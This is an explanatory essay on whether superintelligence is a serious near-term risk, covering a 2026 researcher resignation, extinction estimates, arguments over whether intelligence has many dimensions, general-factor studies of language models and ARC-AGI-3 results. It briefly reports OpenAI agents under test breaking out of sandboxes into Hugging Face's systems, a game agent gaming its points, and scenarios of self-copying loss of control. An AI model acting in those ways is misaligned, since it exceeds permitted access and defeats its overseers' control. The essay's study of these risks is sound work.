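# Is superintelligence a serious near-term risk? The arguments, and how it ranks against other technology risks

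## What exactly is in dispute?

A superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence far better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists, though several leading companies are working towards one. Researchers, officials and philosophers disagree about whether that work puts humanity at serious risk within the next ten years or so, and whether governments and funders should treat the danger as they treat engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The argument goes back to the 1960s and reached a very large audience in September 2026.

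### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes at length, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that many AI developers sincerely fear their own work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

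Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is his own, not the company's.

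That same week, for the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz asked scientists how people should weigh such a fear. Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington and the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told them "We are very far away". He compared an AI that escapes the lab and kills millions with a virus that does the same, and said "it is no contest. The worry is the virus."

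Etzioni was not answering Coxon or Hubinger directly, and their positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni was talking about millions of deaths, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. Hubinger was also talking about systems that do not exist yet. He said that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same. Someone could consistently believe that a virus is more likely than AI to kill millions this year and that AI has a better than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone by 2036. Etzioni and Hubinger do disagree about timing, since "very far away" is hard to reconcile with "within the next decade".

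People also dispute how much the warning itself should count as evidence. Critics say that AI companies talk up the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that suit the incumbents. That charge doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is harder to dismiss for people who still work there. But sincere people can still make wrong forecasts. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the Oxford circle where many of these fears took shape, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers fit every new event into a story more than ten years old.

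Coxon's post was viewed more than 150 million times, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, but the size of its audience doesn't show whether it is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023 that had much the same message and reached far fewer people. He explains the difference with Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread that way as easily as false ones. So the September posts are good evidence of what some senior people inside Anthropic believe, but they only weakly support those beliefs.

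### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), defines superintelligence as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The range of abilities matters as much as their level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, became better at it than any human player but could do nothing else. A superintelligence would beat the best people at Go and also at designing vaccines, breaking into computers, running a company and persuading a parliament.

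Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Such a system could take over a tax adviser's files one week and learn an unfamiliar hospital's scheduling the next, about as well as a capable new employee. Definitions differ a good deal, so a claim that AGI has arrived, or is ten years off, means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using.

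Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Brookings describes a case in which developers trained an agent to collect points in a computer racing game, expecting it to win races. It went round in circles instead because that earned more points. The definition doesn't require a system to have wishes or consciousness, and some arguments about recent incidents are mistaken on this point. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to hold them) were badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but the racing agent also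 did what its score rewarded, and it is a standard example of misalignment.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The incidents of summer 2026 did not meet this definition, because the companies could still shut their models off. Control would be lost if a system copied itself onto thousands of machines that its developer could not find, or if it ran a power grid that nobody could operate without it.

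The last two terms describe the scale of a risk. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people across the world. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow, even if most people survived its arrival.

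### Four claims in one phrase

Anyone who calls superintelligence "a serious near-term risk" is making four claims: that it is possible, that it could come within about ten years, that it would be dangerous, and that it deserves effort now that could otherwise go to other technology risks. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI, accepts all four claims. In *The Problem*, written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human ability is not an upper limit for machines, and they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They expect present methods to lead to human extinction, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. One can hold these claims with much less certainty. In *One of AI's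 most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) treats an AI takeover as a serious possibility but far from certain, and still concludes that developers should probably slow down now. Until this year he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency.

Few people flatly deny that superintelligence is possible. The writer Kevin Kelly comes close, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale on which a machine could overtake people.

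Far more sceptics, Etzioni among them, deny that superintelligence is near. A 2025 Brookings commentary grants that it may be reached one day and that building it before anyone makes progress on misalignment would be extremely risky, but judges the prospect remote. LeCun expects general intelligence to take "years, maybe decades".

LeCun also denies the danger and regards the recent break-ins as preventable engineering failures, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Some researchers in the safety field hold a milder version of this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that language models pick up an understanding of human values from the text they train on, and that because progress has been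 smooth, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. His argument depends mainly on the second point, which holds only as long as no single new model gains a decisive advantage before anyone notices the fault. This camp is still somewhat worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency whom Transformer counts among the reassured, lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction to 5–8%, which is not far below Hubinger's figure.

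Another group accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks the danger comes from the people who use it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but adds that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. People in this group would also spend money on AI risk, but they would spend it on guarding against criminals and governments, and much less of it on the risk of AI acting of its own volition.

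The remaining critics dispute only the claim on effort. Some argue that talk of doomsday distracts from harms already happening and could lead to regulation that favours the technology giants over smaller rivals. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) summarises this argument, which doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible or near.

The claims about possibility, timing and danger combine by multiplication, which explains how moderate disagreements turn into enormous ones. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a person gives 90% to superintelligence being possible, 50% to its arrival within ten years if it is possible, and 20% to extinction if it arrives. Then

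0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09,

or 9%, close to Hubinger's threshold. Cut the chance of arrival from 50% to 5% and the result falls to 0.9%. Two people can therefore agree completely about how dangerous a superintelligence would be and still differ tenfold about the coming decade. The factors also affect one another: an early arrival would leave less time for safety research, so a person who shortens the timeline has some reason to raise the danger as well.

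The claim about effort cannot be multiplied with the others. Bostrom, for example, thought work on the risk should start even if superintelligence were decades away.

### How AI came to stand beside pandemics and nuclear war

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This was a claim about what is possible. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Superhuman intelligence still seemed distant in 2023, and sceptics can fairly cite that.

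Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a detailed argument that superintelligence could be dangerous. He held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. In his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage judged that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously today. Brundage thought the many newspaper replies of the time that listed the weaknesses of existing AI missed the point, because Bostrom's case rested on the difficulty of keeping superintelligent systems safe and very little on how soon they would arrive.

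Brundage also recorded dissent from people who understood the argument. The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, since innovation comes from many places. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suspected that growing complexity might stall research, so that machines could end up with quicker access to knowledge than people but no smarter.

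Eight years later Bengio signed the statement that most people now have in mind when they rank AI against other dangers. The Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In a single sentence, hundreds of prominent people declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority worldwide "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bensinger and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever also signed, and describe them and Bengio as the three most cited living scientists in AI.

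The sentence gives no probability or date and does not mention superintelligence. "Alongside" leaves open whether AI should rank above or below the other two risks. This vagueness allowed people with very different forecasts to sign it, but it also means a finance ministry cannot use the sentence to decide how to divide a budget. Good and Bostrom had asked whether the danger was real. The sentence's main effect was that, after 2023, people also asked how the danger compared with threats for which governments already had staff and plans.

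### Probability, severity and priority

Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. In the simplest method, one multiplies the two:

expected loss = probability × severity.

A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people gives an expected loss of 80 million lives. A 50% chance of an event that kills ten million gives an expected loss of five million. By this measure the first risk is sixteen times as large, although the event will probably never happen. The method is weak when the stakes are that large, because a guess at a small probability can outweigh everything anyone has measured. The ranking then depends heavily on whose guess is used.

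Risk estimates also need a stated time period. Hubinger's covers ten years, while the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for an existential pandemic, which Broad and Metz cite, covers a hundred. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, but neither Hubinger nor Coxon would spread it evenly, because both expect the danger to come from future systems.

The priority a risk deserves depends on its size, but also on when the danger would come, how much extra effort would reduce it, and how many people are already working on it. NASA puts the chance of an asteroid impact that endangers human existence this century at essentially zero, yet it still runs an Asteroid Threat Assessment Project. People who call a danger a low priority mean that the next hour or dollar would do more good elsewhere, and they may still think the danger is possible and even terrible.

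In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings urged policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on AI harms more urgent than superintelligence. It repeated a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng that likens worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars, but accepted that the problem must be faced eventually. This position is coherent but depends heavily on there being plenty of time. Brookings based that premise on the lack of any evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Outsiders cannot check those results, but if he has read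 them correctly, someone who agreed with everything else in the Brookings commentary would have to give superintelligence a higher priority.

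## Does it matter that intelligence has many dimensions?

In a 2017 essay on what he calls the myth of a superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly argued that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he is right, nobody needs to ask when a superintelligence might arrive or what it would do. Only one of his five claims, if true, would make the idea of superintelligence incoherent. The others concern how general, cheap, powerful and useful a machine mind could be.

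### Kelly's five claims

Kelly's main claim is that intelligence has many dimensions. He objects to drawing it as a line, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, with small animals at the low end, geniuses further up and room beyond them for machines. If the line were real, he writes, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on it, but no known measurement would let us do so. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and that future AIs will mostly be different from people without being above them.

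He also denies that human minds are general-purpose. He argues that they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so they are a specialised kind among all possible minds. He says engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will perform worse at each task than a machine built for it. Two hundred years of industry have produced machines that can move faster, lift more and cut better than any human, but no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

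Kelly's claim about cost is a reply to people who think a computer could run a human mind because any computer can, in principle, carry out any computation. He says this principle assumes unlimited memory and time. When these are limited, it matters what the computer is made of, and he thinks only something like living brain tissue would produce very humanlike thought at a reasonable cost.

He adds that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. Temperature and speed have limits, so reason presumably does too, and he asks why that limit could not be at the human level or slightly above it.

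Finally, intelligence is only one factor in progress. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone is enough "thinkism". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells themselves. An AI that tried to design a better AI would also need data, experiments and trial and error.

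Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true. It doesn't have to be humanlike or unlimited, because it "only needs to outperform us".

Copying the brain may well be expensive, but that matters only if there is no other way to build an intelligent machine. Kelly himself gives the example of the aeroplane, which flies with a fixed wing and a propeller instead of flapping. Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird, though they can't perch on a branch.

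The claim about limits is weak for a similar reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can still move much faster than a human runner. Kelly's examples of squirrels and calculators show that people are far below the limit for memory and arithmetic, and it would be a strange coincidence if we had reached it for everything else. The "thinkism" objection is stronger, but it concerns how fast a superintelligence could make progress. It gives good reason to doubt that one would cure cancer in a week, but it applies less to work that happens inside computers, such as finding flaws in software, where an experiment may take seconds.

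That leaves the claims about dimensions and about trade-offs, which need a longer answer.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give the trade-off claim a firmer basis in a July 2017 essay, now available in revised form in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks most of Kelly's points follow from viewing intelligence as biologists view fitness in evolution, as adaptation to a niche. In his view, believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a dial that one can keep turning up.

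His mathematical example is a set of results by David Wolpert and William Macready, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. They concern algorithms that look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another, never the same one twice. Wolpert and Macready proved that if one averages over every possible problem, and counts each problem equally, all such algorithms perform equally well. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

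Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem f, m is the number of candidates tried, and d is the series of results that the algorithm gets.

A small example shows why this is true. Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not hold a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. A player who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whether she picks the boxes at random or chooses the second carefully after seeing what is in the first.

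Now suppose that A and B always match, so either both hold a prize or neither does. Only four arrangements remain. A player who opens A and B finds a prize in two of the four, while a player who opens A and C finds a prize in three. A player who has noticed the pattern now does better on average than one who hasn't.

Hoel applies the idea to biology. One can define an organism that is fitter in every environment than anything living there, hardier than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas, but nobody could build it. He thinks the same of superintelligence. No single brain or network, he writes, will play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination, because adapting a system to one task makes it worse at others.

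The theorems don't support this, because they average over all possible problems. Nearly all of those are patternless, like the eight arrangements of boxes, while the problems people care about have structure, like the four. Hoel concedes the point, saying he does not want to rely on the mathematics directly, and offers a looser "principle" instead. A reader commenting on the essay points out that people do no better than lizards on average across all possible problems, yet in practice are better at a huge variety of things. The theorems allow for that gap, so they also allow for one between people and something more capable.

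The looser principle is more plausible, since trade-offs are real. But they only limit a system that has reached the boundary of what is possible, where any gain in one skill requires a loss in another. A system short of that boundary can improve at many tasks at once, and the same reader suggests that humans could be a long way from it. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like throwing stones at mammoths, which an AI could give up to get better at predicting the stock market.

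Hoel's evidence for the principle is also dated. He cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another, and a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. In a later note, he grants that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. He now has to show that the boundary lies just above the human level, and the theorems don't establish where it lies.

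### Being better without a common scale

Felten answers the claim about dimensions with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of these, so each is better at the job than he is, no matter how running is weighed against throwing.

Economists call this relation Pareto dominance. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be one system's scores on n abilities and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) another's. Then x Pareto-dominates y if

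xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every ability i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one.

The definition requires ranking minds within each ability, but not weighing one ability against another. If x dominates y, any weighted average with positive weights puts x above y, so the choice of weights can't change the result. Many pairs remain unranked. A parrot, for example, is better than an octopus at some things and worse at others, so neither dominates. Kelly is therefore right that minds can't all be ranked in a single order, but he is wrong to infer that no mind can be smarter than another.

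Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) refine his objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. Suppose a researcher lists every kind of task, weights them all and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 on "Model X". Some "Model Y", about as plausible, would give a very different result. This seems right for today's systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. But if a system beat people at every task on the list, it would score higher than them on both models.

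Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that no finite being could succeed at every possible goal in every possible environment, so no system could dominate all conceivable tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require this. It allows a few exceptions, so a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion but worse at tying shoelaces would still qualify.

One of Felten's readers made a fair complaint about the baseball analogy at the time. We know the component skills of a centre fielder, but we have no comparable list for intelligence. Without one, it would be hard to certify that a system had surpassed us in every respect, though the system could still beat us at each task we can think of.

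A system might also be dangerous without surpassing humans on every dimension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use Susan Schneider's term "savant" for an AI that is far above human ability in restricted applications and far below it elsewhere. A calculator is a harmless savant because arithmetic alone gives no power over people. A savant at designing pathogens or breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it could not follow a children's story. The same is true of Kelly's machines. No single machine beats a human body at everything, but a tank doesn't need to climb stairs to be dangerous. The number of dimensions doesn't settle how far mental skill turns into power over people.

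### Do the abilities rise together?

For superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense, the number of dimensions still matters, and probability shows how much. Suppose that ten abilities count, and that some future system has a 0.9 chance of beating people at each. The numbers are invented. If the abilities are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the rest, the chance of beating people at all ten is

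0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With a hundred independent abilities, which is nearer to what Kelly has in mind, the chance that a system beats people at all of them falls to about 1 in 38,000. If the system instead beats people at either all of them or none, the chance is 0.9 however many abilities there are. A simple bell-curve model of ten abilities gives about 0.60 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.70 when the correlation is 0.73. If the definition requires winning at only nine of the ten, the chance is 0.74 even when the abilities are independent.

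So Kelly needs more than many dimensions. He needs them to be fairly independent, or to work against each other.

Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between tests. A single general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have since run the same analysis on language models, using their scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

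An early study of language models somewhat favours Kelly. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is the kind of trade-off Hoel describes. But the average correlation between tasks was still 0.56, and the three factors were positively correlated with each other. The statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with so few models.

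Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the usual human figure. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They warn that their tests may have inflated the result, because all of them were verbal or mathematical and none involved spatial ability. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI, attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and one partly to test batteries that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

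Later analyses mostly find a large common factor, but their estimates of its size differ. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI analysed the scores on the 39 benchmarks in its capabilities index (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*). The first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounts for about half of it. A weaker second component separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also finds a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

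*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, and the first component explains 90% of the variance among the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks. But he believes the common factor is weakening. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. He attributes the fall to companies specialising, but each group contains only seven models, so it may be due to chance.

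After removing the common factor, he also finds negative correlations for seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of −0.24, and takes this to mean that models gain some skills at the expense of others. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because his five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor. What remains of each score is therefore roughly its distance from the model's own average. The five distances must add up to about zero, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

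### Why the scores move together

A common factor in models' test scores doesn't prove that the models have a single underlying ability. Psychologists have disputed the same inference about people for a century, because a general factor can also appear when each test draws on many separate processes and different tests share some of them.

Newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks. In an undated analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in how they rank models, but cautioned that wide gaps between release dates inflate such figures. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, his first component fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains only part of the common factor.

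Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that size explains about a quarter of the variance in that score. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

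Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness leaves two possibilities open. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised training data as better evidence.

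The contingent world is closer to Kelly's, but it is less comforting than he might hope, because money is also a common cause. If developers keep paying for progress in every ability, the abilities will keep rising together, and the chance of beating people at all ten will stay nearer to 0.9 than to 0.35. In this world, however, progress would slow when investment did, and abilities nobody had paid for could lag far behind.

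The correlations come from comparing models with one another, not with people, so they support only limited conclusions about superintelligence. A model could beat all its rivals on every test and still lose to an ordinary person on half of them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and a small group of people the same tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. The best models matched or beat people on text but did worse on pictures. In a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, the people had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while some models made mistakes even when given the full history. A common factor among models makes broad superiority easier to reach than it would be if their abilities were independent, but it doesn't make models fail at the same things as people.

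### What survives of the argument

Kelly's essay does rule out the idea that AI will advance along a single scale and pass human level on a particular day. Felten agrees with him on this point. If machine intelligence stays many-sided, Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, "in more and more dimensions". There may then be no clear moment when AI reaches human level, and a government that waited for one before acting could wait too long. Schneider adds that a system could become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage.

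Because intelligence has no single scale, two common arguments about current systems are also weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few people would make. If they are right, an absurd mistake on an easy question is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and a brilliant score on an IQ test is equally poor evidence that it has abilities beyond that kind of puzzle.

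Kelly put the chance of superhuman AI above zero, called it a remote existential threat worth considering, and agreed that engineers should work out how to give AI values that match ours. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, which justifies some preparation but shouldn't govern everything else we do. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike from the asteroids they have counted, but Kelly had no comparable data, and knowing that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't provide any. His low estimate also rested on his finding no evidence in 2017 that AI performance was growing exponentially, a claim about the pace of progress that later measurements can test.

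## Do current AI systems have general capability?

Kelly's doubts applied to any machine mind, but a more common reason for giving superintelligence a low priority is the limits of current AI systems. On this view, these systems do well at what their developers trained them to do but fail at other tasks in ways a competent adult would not, so a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything is a long way off.

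### The case against generality

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests for AI, gives a demanding version of this argument in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field of work if their training data covers it well and it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, with tests that a program either passes or fails, but running a school does not. People aren't limited in this way, the foundation argues, because they can reason about subjects they know little about. It thinks models still depend on task-specific training and expects new abilities to arrive where companies find them worth paying for, which is close to Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

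Sceptics also point to specific gaps in current systems' abilities. A language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so it doesn't retain what it works out for a user unless other software saves it. It learns about physical tasks such as washing up from text and pictures, which prepare it poorly for doing them. It can also competently complete a long project that a person with better judgement would have dropped at the start.

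In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported LeCun's view that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a working model of the physical world, which it would need to foresee the results of its own actions. He thinks a different design would reach human-level intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks become unreliable when a case differs much from their training data. In September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was AGI. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, said in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that current models are very good at particular problems, which is different from being more intelligent than a person in every domain. That is true, but it only shows that superintelligence has not arrived.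 Marcus's claim is stronger, and anyone can test it by giving a system an unfamiliar task.

### Two ways to measure generality

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts, which a child can pick up in an afternoon. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) call generalisation to novel tasks the essence of intelligence, and contrast it with skill at tasks that one can prepare for. Their foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

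The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it the first time they saw it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that an average person would finish them all.

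The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of moves that a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI used. An AI that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents a lucky shortcut from inflating the total.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Marcus and Bengio, instead defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of factor analysis, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. The measure covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

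| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information for later use, such as a colleague's name or the way an office wants its accounts laid out. On retrieval, both produced ideas and words fluently but earned none of the points for not making things up.

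The totals depend on the decision to add the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would mean scoring each model by its lowest ability, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0% and show no progress in the two years between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to any single score for intelligence also applies to the choice of weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out physical skills because they wanted to measure mental abilities.

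The two measures can give very different weight to the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test of adaptation, which requires the subject to infer an unstated rule from simple feedback on its answers. GPT-5 failed this test and lost one point out of a hundred. Chollet considers adapting to unfamiliar situations to be most of intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scoring formula penalizes wasted moves heavily, but wasted moves alone can't explain a score this low. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so any level it completes scores about 4% or more. A total of 0.50% therefore means that the model failed at least seven-eighths of the test, counting levels by their weight.

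In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the figure to compare with the March results. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model receives on each turn, what it can store and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above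 its best result in the Standard harness. A person would also do worse if they had only their notes to remind them of what had just happened.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official test understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, finished all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher numbers, but customers can use the same features, so 99.9% is the better guide to what a deployed system could do on these games, while 62.7% is better for comparing models or measuring progress. Many headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its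 own coverage did the same.

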